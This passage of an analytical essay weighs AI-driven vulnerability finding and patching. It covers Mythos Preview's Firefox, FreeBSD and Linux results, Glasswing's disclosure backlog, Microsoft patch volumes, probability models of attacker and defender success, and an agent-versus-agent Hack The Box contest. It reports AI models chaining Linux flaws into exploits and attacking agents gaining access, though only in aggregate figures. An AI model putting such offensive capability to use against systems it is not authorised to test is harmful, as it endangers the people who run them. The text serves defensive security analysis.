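Of the FreeBSD reports that reached runtime checking, 31% gained runtime evidence. If the 704 waiting reports fared the same, about 218 more would gain evidence and about eight more would be confirmed as exploitable. Those estimates are too high if the most promising reports were checked first. The table contains no dates, so it shows where reports piled up but not how many the system can process per week. It also doesn't show how many reports the projects' maintainers would accept.

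### Firefox's fixes in April 2026

Of the 271 bugs in Firefox 150 that Mozilla credited to Mythos Preview, 180 were of high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Pesoli and colleagues describe the pipeline behind the fixes:

1. Mozilla built the harness on the infrastructure it already used for fuzzing.
2. Agents wrote and ran test cases in parallel on temporary virtual machines.
3. The pipeline compared the results with known bugs to remove duplicates, and entered new ones in Mozilla's bug tracker.
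4. Bugs then went through triage, patch testing and release.

Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs from all sources in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose*. That was more than five times the previous monthly record of 76, set in March. Fixing capacity is therefore not always as rigid as in the queue example, though Mozilla has paid engineers and a working release process.

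April's total averages about 100 fixes a week, but one month isn't enough to tell whether Mozilla could keep up that rate. Engineers may have put off other work, and some of the bugs may have been found before April. The total also excludes confirmed bugs still open at the end of the month, so it doesn't show whether the backlog grew.

### Anthropic's disclosure ledger

Volunteers maintain many open-source projects and have no staff to reassign when reports of flaws arrive. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, gives industry and open-source partners access to Mythos so they can search important software for flaws. Anthropic also sends its own findings to open-source maintainers and lists those findings in a public ledger.

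Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck criticised the results in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). As of its 2 November update, the ledger marked only 217 findings as fixed. According to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), 1,654 of the ledger's 7,349 entries are duplicates and 419 have been withdrawn. The remaining 5,276 are the 217 fixed findings, 4,866 more that Anthropic has reported to maintainers, and 193 that it has yet to report.

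Anthropic had not answered a request for comment when Poireault's article appeared. A month earlier, the company had acknowledged in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings".

Anthropic's dashboard gives a higher count of 629 patched vulnerabilities. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 are those of the 629 that the ledger labels "fixed". Some of the 4,866 reported findings therefore probably have patches already. Cornelißen also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and ends its article by advertising its products. The larger count does not show whether users have installed the patches.

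Two dates are needed to calculate a rate. Openwall (2026) preserves the dashboard's figures for 22 May, about 23 weeks before the November update.

| | 22 May | 2 November | Average change per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | +149 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 | +23 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 | +126 |

At 23 patches a week, clearing the 4,458 open reports would take almost four years, even if Anthropic sent no more. This estimate is rough because some of the reports are false and need no patch, and patches for recent reports may be on their way. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the report total was also lower in November than in October because the company had found duplicates and stopped counting them.

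VulnCheck emphasises that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between 8 September and 2 November, or about two a week. That rate is a poor measure of how fast maintainers work, because Anthropic updates the ledger in occasional batches and the "fixed" label covers only about a third of the known patches.

The dashboard also shows findings queuing before they reach maintainers. Of the 6,009 findings that outside firms had confirmed, Anthropic had sent only 1,862 to maintainers. It attributes part of this gap to limited capacity, and some of the bugs were already known. Another 3,225 findings went to maintainers without outside review.

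Bajaj's group at Arizona State University has a similar but smaller queue. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) reports about 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel, found with AI help. Just over 20 have CVE numbers, and the researchers are still disclosing the rest.

#### Sending reports without review

In October 2026, Anthropic began offering maintainers its OSS Scanner, which sends the model's reports directly to projects that sign up, bypassing Anthropic's review queue. More reports go out each week because the maintainers confirm them instead of Anthropic. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

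In early results from curl, VulnCheck counts 34 published reports. Curl's maintainers rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, accepted six as low severity, and had yet to decide on nine. Precision among the 25 decided reports was 24%, far below the 94.2% that outside firms recorded for the findings they reviewed. The two figures use different standards, but curl's better reflects the work its maintainers faced.

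Cornelißen says that since 26 October, curl has accepted low- and medium-severity reports only as public issues because of an "avalanche" of reports from all sources. Cornelißen runs a smaller programme that checks every finding before sending it. It has reported 120 findings to 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Part of the difference from Glasswing may be that 120 reports are too few to overload maintainers.

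### Microsoft's monthly releases

Microsoft's totals measure the final stage, the release of fixes. The company fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. That is more than six times the 219 listed in Microsoft's *June 2026 Security Updates* (2026), and more than the 1,250 that Zero Day Initiative's *The October 2025 Security Update Review* (2025) gives for all of 2020.

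The number of Microsoft fixes rose unevenly. Qualys' *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, September 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) reports 570 in July, 400 in August and 974 in September. Totals also depend on the counting method, since The Stack's *Microsoft shatters Patch Tuesday record with nearly 1,000 fixes released* (2026) puts July's above 630.

These figures show Microsoft can prepare and ship far more fixes in a month than it used to. They don't show how many flaws it found in that month, how long each one had waited, or how many remain open. A record month could mean Microsoft is clearing its backlog, or that findings are arriving faster than it can ship fixes. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* quotes Microsoft as expecting its patch numbers to "continue trending larger for some time", which fits either explanation.

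### Old code and new changes

A first scan of an old codebase finds flaws that have built up over many years. Some of the Firefox bugs were up to 20 years old. Once a team has fixed these flaws, later scans find fewer. Checking each new change is ongoing work, and the amount depends on how fast programmers introduce flaws.

Yun and colleagues calculate the number of open vulnerabilities by adding arrivals to the previous number and subtracting departures. Their model removes a flaw once somebody exploits it, but in a codebase it stays until somebody fixes it. A version for a codebase needs five quantities:

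- N is the number of vulnerabilities in the released code, including those nobody has found.
- A is the number of new vulnerabilities that programmers write each week.
- q is the share of these that a check catches before release.
- F is the number of vulnerabilities fixed in released code each week.
- e is the average number of new vulnerabilities that each fix introduces.

Then:

N next week = N + (1 − q)A − F + eF

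The stock falls when more vulnerabilities leave than enter:

(1 − e)F > (1 − q)A

Suppose the released code contains 2,000 vulnerabilities. Each week, programmers write 40 new ones, a check catches half of those before release, and maintainers fix 30 old ones without introducing any more. The total then falls by ten a week. Finding more old vulnerabilities doesn't change this rate, as long as the scanner finds enough to keep the maintainers busy.

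If each week's scan finds 5% of the vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet, it finds 100 in the first week. Doubling this rate to 10% makes no difference to the total stock for about 160 weeks, because the maintainers still fix 30 a week. After they have cleared the backlog, the stock settles at about 400 with the 5% rate and about 200 with the 10% rate. At either level, each week's scan finds 20 vulnerabilities and 20 new ones enter.

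A better model can help much sooner if it checks new changes. With a check that catches 25% of new flaws, 30 enter the released code each week and the stock stays level. Doubling the catch rate to 50% makes the stock start falling immediately. This assumes that programmers correct the caught flaws themselves, without taking maintainers' time away from old ones.

The Decoder reports that Mozilla plans to check every new change to Firefox automatically. Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, has called the browser's defects "finite" and said that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*. Any one version of Firefox has a finite number of flaws, but as long as some new flaws pass the check, the number remaining will level off above zero. Mozilla also can't tell from the number of fixes how close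 it is to finding them all.

AI could also write the patches, which would raise F if the patches worked. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six complex, high-impact vulnerabilities. Both models rarely blocked every known line of attack without changing how the program behaved. Simpler flaws may be easier to patch, and newer models may do better. Still, if one in every three fixes in the example introduced a new vulnerability, the stock would stop falling.

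BUGSTONE-E2E tests each patch by checking that the attack fails on the patched program and works again after the system removes the patch. This guards against a patch that stops the attack only by breaking the program. All 23 patches in a trial passed, though 12 were for small exercise programs. The test covers only the demonstrated attack, so a maintainer still has to look for other routes to the same flaw.

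Cosandal and colleagues also consider how to divide a fixed budget between discovering vulnerabilities sooner and patching them faster. In their model, the best plan is to first fund enough patching to keep up with new vulnerabilities, then split the rest equally between faster discovery and spare patching capacity. The equal split assumes that raising either rate by one unit costs the same. AI has probably made discovery cheaper than patching, so a team would need to use its own costs to find the right split.

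## Why an attacker reads the same rate differently

Because an attacker may need only one vulnerability, a test result that looks poor to a defender can look excellent to an attacker.

For example, Carlini and colleagues graded Mythos Preview's runs on roughly 7,000 OSS-Fuzz entry points by the worst crash in each run. The five levels ranged from a basic crash to a full control-flow hijack, in which the model controls which instructions the program executes. With one run per entry point, Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes at the two lowest levels, a handful at the next two, and ten full hijacks. Its predecessors, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each reached the third level once and never went higher.

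For a defender, ten hijacks in 7,000 runs is a rate of about 0.14%, and it gives no assurance that the other 6,990 entry points are safe. An attacker now has ten different, fully patched programs that may be open to attack. The failed runs cost money but don't make those ten less useful.

The value of the result also depends on whether the attacker needs a particular project. The entry points belong to about a thousand projects. An attacker who would accept any of them has ten candidates, but one who needs a specific project has only about a 1% chance of a hijack. The entry points were written for testing, so an attacker would still have to reach the same flaw in software that people run.

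### The chance of at least one find

Suppose a codebase contains 50 vulnerabilities, and a search has a 10% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The search finds five on average, a recall of 10%. The chance that it misses all 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so an attacker who runs it has about a 99.5% chance of finding at least one.

Now suppose that a defender has already fixed each vulnerability with probability d. The attacker's chance of finding any particular one still in place falls to 0.1(1 − d), so:

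chance of at least one usable find = 1 − (1 − 0.1(1 − d))⁵⁰

| Chance that the defender has fixed each vulnerability | Attacker's usable finds, on average | Attacker's chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 99.5% |
| 10% | 4.5 | 99.1% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 92% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 39% |
| 99% | 0.05 | 5% |

The second row shows a defender who runs the same search once and fixes everything it finds, which barely lowers the attacker's chance of success. Reaching 90% coverage takes 22 independent searches, and reaching 99% takes 44. Fixing the last few flaws lowers the attacker's chance the most, but those flaws are usually also the most expensive to find.

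Several attackers may search the same code. Even if the defender has fixed 99% of the vulnerabilities, there is a 28% chance that at least one of ten attackers searching independently finds one that remains. More attackers could raise that only to about 39%, because that is the chance that any vulnerability remains.

Uneven difficulty makes the defender's job harder. In the earlier imaginary codebase, a scan has a 90% chance of finding each of 20 easy vulnerabilities and a 5% chance of finding each of 80 hard ones. Ten scans by the defender would almost certainly find all the easy ones but miss about 48 of the hard ones. A single scan by an attacker would then have a 91% chance of finding at least one that the defender missed.

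### Anderson's example

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson made a similar argument with an imaginary contest. Paddy wants to break into a British Army computer, and Brian has to find the bugs before Paddy does. The system has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to appear, so someone testing the whole system finds a bug about every 1,000 hours. Paddy can do 1,000 hours of testing a year, and Brian can do 10 million.

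According to Anderson, Paddy finds one bug in the first year and Brian finds 100,000, which gives Brian a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. Anderson's inputs actually give Brian about 10,000 bugs and a 1% chance. The printed figures would require 100 million hours of testing. The correction strengthens Anderson's conclusion, because Brian's chance is a tenth of the printed figure. At that rate, Brian would need about 230 years to reach a 90% chance of having found any given bug.

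Anderson considered three things that might help Brian. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, Paddy needs about 100 helpers, which is still far less effort than Brian's. A single change might also remove many bugs at once. For example, a new compiler could do this for stack overflows, the type of error in the FreeBSD flaw. Or the designers could make the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find all its bugs. Anderson thought this unlikely to happen soon, because it would make applications harder to develop.

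The compiler and the smaller critical part are the more promising options, since neither requires Brian to find each bug before an attacker does. Claude's proofs that certain library entry points cannot crash also rule out a whole type of failure.

### When one vulnerability is not enough

Attackers do not always get in with the first vulnerability they find. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists "Attackers Only Need One Success" as an advantage for attackers and "Attackers must penetrate all defenses" as one for defenders. Both can be true, because a vulnerability may get an attacker through only one of several defences.

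Linux, for example, places its core code and data at random positions in memory. An attacker who can use one flaw to write to memory doesn't know what the write will hit, and may need a second flaw that reads memory to find out. Carlini and colleagues report nearly a dozen cases in which Mythos Preview combined two, three or four vulnerabilities to take full control of a Linux machine where it already had ordinary user access. The model also found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it could not exploit any of them, even after several thousand scans.

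Partial defence is much more effective when an attacker needs a chain of vulnerabilities. Suppose 25 of the 50 vulnerabilities in the example allow reading and 25 allow writing, and an exploit needs one of each. The attacker's chance of success is then the chance of finding a usable read flaw multiplied by the chance of finding a usable write flaw.

| Share fixed by the defender | Attacker needs any one flaw | Attacker needs one of each kind |
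|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.5% | 86% |
| 90% | 39% | 5% |
| 99% | 5% | 0.06% |

The FreeBSD flaw shows why a defender can't count on this. FreeBSD had a check that normally detects overwritten memory, but the compiler left it out of the affected function because of the type of data it used. FreeBSD also didn't randomise the position of its core code. Mythos Preview could therefore take over the machine with that one overflow, after obtaining identifying details from a request that needed no password. Carlini and colleagues write that they might have dismissed the flaw as unexploitable from reading the code alone.

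Many flaws are useless to an attacker, even in a chain. In another test, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known memory flaws in Linux. It selected 40 as potentially exploitable and built working exploits in more than half of its attempts on those 40. That is at least 21 of the original 100, although the model could add other flaws to complete a chain. If only a fifth of the vulnerabilities in the 50-flaw example were exploitable and none had been fixed, an attacker would have a 64% chance of finding a usable one, instead of 99.5%.

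Attackers exploit an even smaller share of recorded vulnerabilities. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November 2026, more than twice the total for 2025. The share that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. That low share is less reassuring than it looks, because if the total doubles and the share stays the same, the number of exploited vulnerabilities also doubles.

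The other 98.6% are not necessarily harmless, because attackers may ignore a usable flaw if they already have an easier way in, such as a password. Pesoli and colleagues cite a 2025 Verizon report in which attackers first got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 20% of breaches and by abusing login credentials in 22%.

Pesoli and colleagues also point out that buyers in the exploit market pay the most for working attacks, not individual bugs. In 2024, one buyer reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days and up to $3 million for Chrome zero-days. Those prices cover reliability, secrecy and exclusive use as well as discovery, so a bug found by a cheap scan isn't worth a comparable amount on its own.

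### The cost of failed attempts

An attacker can download an open-source program and test it in private. A failed run costs money for computing time, about $20 in the OpenBSD campaign, but does not alert the defender.

An attacker can also spend much less on validation. In the earlier example, a scan of 10,000 functions produced 214 reports, of which 14 were true. A defender who wants all 14 has to check every report. An attacker who can use any one of them, and checks the reports in random order, reaches the first true one after about 14 checks on average. At $150 per check, the attacker spends about $2,150 and the defender spends $32,100.

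Failures matter more for an attacker on a live system, where an attempt can trigger an alarm or lead the defender to change something. The AI Security Institute's test network had no security team watching it, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs don't show how often it would have succeeded before someone noticed.

Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, models both situations. In the simpler model, an attack must get past n defences, each of which fails with probability p. With N independent attacks, the chance of at least one breach is:

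1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

This has the same form as the calculation for 50 vulnerabilities, except that each success now requires every defence to fail. If p is 43%, five attacks against ten defences have about a 0.1% chance of causing a breach. A million attacks, 200,000 times as many, would be practically certain to cause one, but increasing the defences from ten to 25 would bring the chance back below 0.1%.

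This works only if both the attacks and the defences are independent. Lohn notes that worms and networks of hijacked computers typically make identical attacks, which all succeed or all fail, so repeating them doesn't help. AI could make attacks more varied. Defences can also fail together, for example if several rely on the same password. Carlini and colleagues warn that defences that only make an attack tedious may become much weaker against a model that can work through the steps quickly, which would raise p.

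In Lohn's more complex model, attackers can learn. A defence stays beaten once they beat it, but each attempt risks detection. In one example, attackers face 15 defences that each take 20 attempts to beat on average, with a 5% chance of detection per attempt. Lohn calculates a chance of less than 5% that any of 100,000 attackers gets through undetected.

This result is too optimistic, because the calculation gives every attacker the average number of attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, some attackers will get through quickly by luck. An attacker then has about a 51% chance of beating each defence before being detected, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of beating all 15. With 100,000 attackers, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99%.

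Lohn's broader conclusion still holds, since 22 defences would bring the chance back below 5%. The model also leaves out an advantage for the defender, who can detect one attacker and then change a password or apply a patch, which can shut out others who were relying on the same weakness.

### How often two searchers find the same flaw

The calculations for the 50 vulnerabilities assume that the defender is no more likely to have fixed a flaw the attacker finds than any other flaw. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender is better off than its recall suggests.

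Suppose each side finds five of the 50 vulnerabilities, and the defender fixes its five first. If the two searches always find the same five, the attacker's chance of a usable find is zero, even though the defender missed 90% of the vulnerabilities. If the searches are independent, the attacker's chance is about 99%. The defender's protection therefore depends on the share of the attacker's finds that it has already fixed, and that share can replace d in the formula.

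Two studies from 2017 measured how often different people find the same vulnerability. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017), from the research organisation RAND Corporation, examined 207 exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. It divided the period into intervals and measured the share of the secret vulnerabilities that other people had found and made public by the end of each. The median share was 5.7% for one-year intervals and 0.87% for 90-day intervals. On average, a vulnerability stayed secret for 6.9 years.

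*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) searched the records of software makers and an open-source project for duplicates and found higher rates. Of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, 12.7% had at least two independent discoverers. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. An earlier version gave rates about three percentage points higher for the two browsers, partly because it counted some automatic duplicates and repeat reports from the same person.

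Herr and colleagues counted repeated reports of the same vulnerability to the people responsible for the software, while Ablon's RAND study compared one group's secret vulnerabilities with public knowledge. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the RAND data is small and may be unusual, and that how often secret vulnerabilities become public is not quite what worries critics of governments that keep them. The overlap between two rivals who both keep their finds secret could be higher or lower than the rates in these studies.

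For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Herr and colleagues' data came within a month of the first disclosure. New tools or ideas may lead several people to the same flaw at about the same time. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years before two groups found it within days of each other. But nobody can rediscover a flaw once it is fixed, so records from well-maintained software will tend to show a low rediscovery rate, with most duplicates appearing early.

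Taken at face value, either rate would give a defender very little protection. If the defender had already fixed 12.7% of the attacker's finds, the attacker in the example would still have a 99.0% chance of at least one usable find. At 5.7%, the chance would be 99.3%.

These rates come from people using many different methods, and AI searches may overlap much more. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's study, two runs of the same model and software shared roughly 52% to 91% of their finds, depending on the combination. If a defender had fixed that share of an attacker's five expected finds, the attacker's chance would be about 91% at the lowest overlap and 37% at the highest. Those figures apply only to an attacker who uses the same system as the defender and runs it once. The attacker could add runs or switch to another model, just as a defender can.

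High overlap also makes timing more important. A defender who gets a new model first, as Anthropic's partners did with Mythos, can fix the flaws that the model finds easily before attackers have a similar model. This head start helps less if the fixes wait in a queue for months.

### Fixes that reach some users and not others

A single fix protects everybody who installs it, so an attacker who has spent months on an exploit can lose most of its value in one update. In this respect, the common claim that the defender has to find everything overstates the problem.

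Publishing a fix also helps attackers target anyone who hasn't installed it. Carlini and colleagues call a patch a "roadmap to the bug", because it shows which code was wrong. Mythos Preview's exploits for old Linux flaws show that a model can then do much of the work of turning a known flaw into an exploit.

Many organisations are slow to install updates. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. They call companies that neglect security "trailing-edge organizations", and argue that many of these have escaped so far because skilled attackers were scarce. If AI makes attacks cheaper, companies that were not worth attacking before may become targets.

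Suppose a software maker fixes 99% of the 50 vulnerabilities, and 70% of its customers install every fix while the other 30% install none. The attacker has a 5% chance of finding a way into the updated systems and a 99.5% chance of finding one into the others. The average is about 33%, but an attacker who can choose among customers would target those who haven't updated, and the maker's high fix rate doesn't protect them.

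### When more searching favours the defender

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) concludes that when both sides search harder, the added effort helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their model has N vulnerabilities. The attacker puts in effort A and the defender puts in effort D, where one unit of effort finds one vulnerability on average. The expected number of zero-days that the attacker acquires is:

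min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of vulnerabilities that the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defender has missed. With ten vulnerabilities and equal effort, the result rises and then falls:

| Vulnerabilities each side finds, of 10 | Zero-days the attacker acquires |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0 |

When both sides put in little effort, they mostly find different vulnerabilities, so more effort by both gives the attacker more vulnerabilities that the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this "gap exploitation". As effort keeps increasing, the defender finds so many that few are left for the attacker to find alone, which they call "defensive saturation". If both sides put in equal effort, the turning point comes when each finds half of the vulnerabilities.

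The same thing happens in Anderson's example if AI multiplies the testing that both sides can do. Suppose Brian fixes every bug he finds, and after one year we count the bugs that only Paddy has found.

| Testing by both sides | Bugs Paddy finds | Bugs Paddy finds and Brian misses |
|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times as much | 10 | 9 |
| 100 times as much | 100 | 37 |
| 1,000 times as much | 1,000 | 0.05 |

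Brian does 10,000 times as much testing as Paddy in every row, but that advantage helps him only once he can cover nearly the whole system.

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model makes the simplifying assumptions that the two sides find vulnerabilities independently, that no new ones appear during the search, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until none are left to find. They report that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions, such as diminishing returns. They also point out that automated tools might lead both sides to the same flaws more often, which would favour the defender. But in the long run, the defender must find most of the vulnerabilities, and find them faster than programmers add new ones.

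The turning point also depends on how the attacker measures success. Once each side finds more than half of the vulnerabilities, the average number of zero-days falls, but the chance of having at least one stays high for much longer, so an attacker who needs only one keeps the advantage. With 50 vulnerabilities and equal, independent searches, that chance is still 99% when each side finds 90% of them, and 39% when each side finds 99%. It drops to 5% only when each side finds about 99.9%.

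Most of the systems tested on wolfSSL found well under half of the known vulnerabilities. If attackers and defenders used separate tools of that quality, moderate improvements would still favour attackers under the model. Defenders can also be finding nearly all of the easy flaws while better AI models bring the hard ones within an attacker's reach.

Murphy and Stone accept the general argument but doubt that it describes most companies. Vulnerabilities differ in value, systems keep changing, and fixes can introduce new flaws. Above all, the model's later stage applies only if defenders invest. For a company that neither searches for vulnerabilities nor installs fixes, D is zero, and every improvement in the attacker's tools leaves it worse off.

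Carlini and colleagues also predict a difficult transition followed by an advantage for defenders. They compare language models with fuzzers. Some people feared fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but they became a standard defensive tool. The comparison is encouraging, but it doesn't show how long the transition will last. Anthropic sells the models, so it has a commercial interest in the optimistic view.

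### A contest between attacking and defending agents

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested attack and defence under the same conditions. They ran 23 matches on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers. In each match, two teams had 15 minutes to defend their own vulnerable machine and attack the other team's identical one. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, both using Claude Sonnet 4. The defending agent had full control of its machine, while the attacking agent started with only its opponent's network address.

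The 23 matches gave 46 results for each role. The attacking agent gained initial access to the other machine in 13 of them, or 28.3%. The defending agent's success rate depended heavily on the definition:

| Definition of defensive success | Results, of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent patched at least one vulnerability | 25 | 54.3% |
| It also kept the machine's services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
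| In addition, the opponent never gained access | 7 | 15.2% |
| The opponent never gained access, for whatever reason | 33 | 71.7% |

Balassone and colleagues compare the attack rate with the rates in the first three rows. Defence did significantly better than attack under the first definition (p = 0.02), but the difference was not statistically significant under the next two. The defending agent often lost availability by changing settings unrelated to the vulnerability, such as those for remote login.

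The last row follows from the attack rate, since 13 of the 46 machines had an intruder and 33 did not. An owner who cares only about break-ins would use this row, but it gives the defending agent credit for attacks that failed on their own. The third row has the opposite problem, because it counts a machine that nobody entered as a defensive failure if the agent didn't patch anything.

Balassone and colleagues describe the results under the stricter definitions as near-parity, but 46 results are too few to establish that. Under the strictest definition, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 percentage points in the defender's favour to 30 in the attacker's. The agents also needed some human help. The rates are out of date because Claude Sonnet 4 is far behind the models of late 2026.

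The contest also didn't measure either side's coverage. Hack The Box doesn't list the vulnerabilities on each machine, so a defending agent that patched one flaw may have left others. The short time limit probably held back attackers as well, since only one team gained full control of its opponent's machine.

Each attacking agent had a single target. If an attacker could try ten similar machines, and the 28.3% success rate applied independently to each, the attacker would have about a 96% chance of getting into at least one. A defender responsible for all ten would have about a 4% chance of keeping them all secure.
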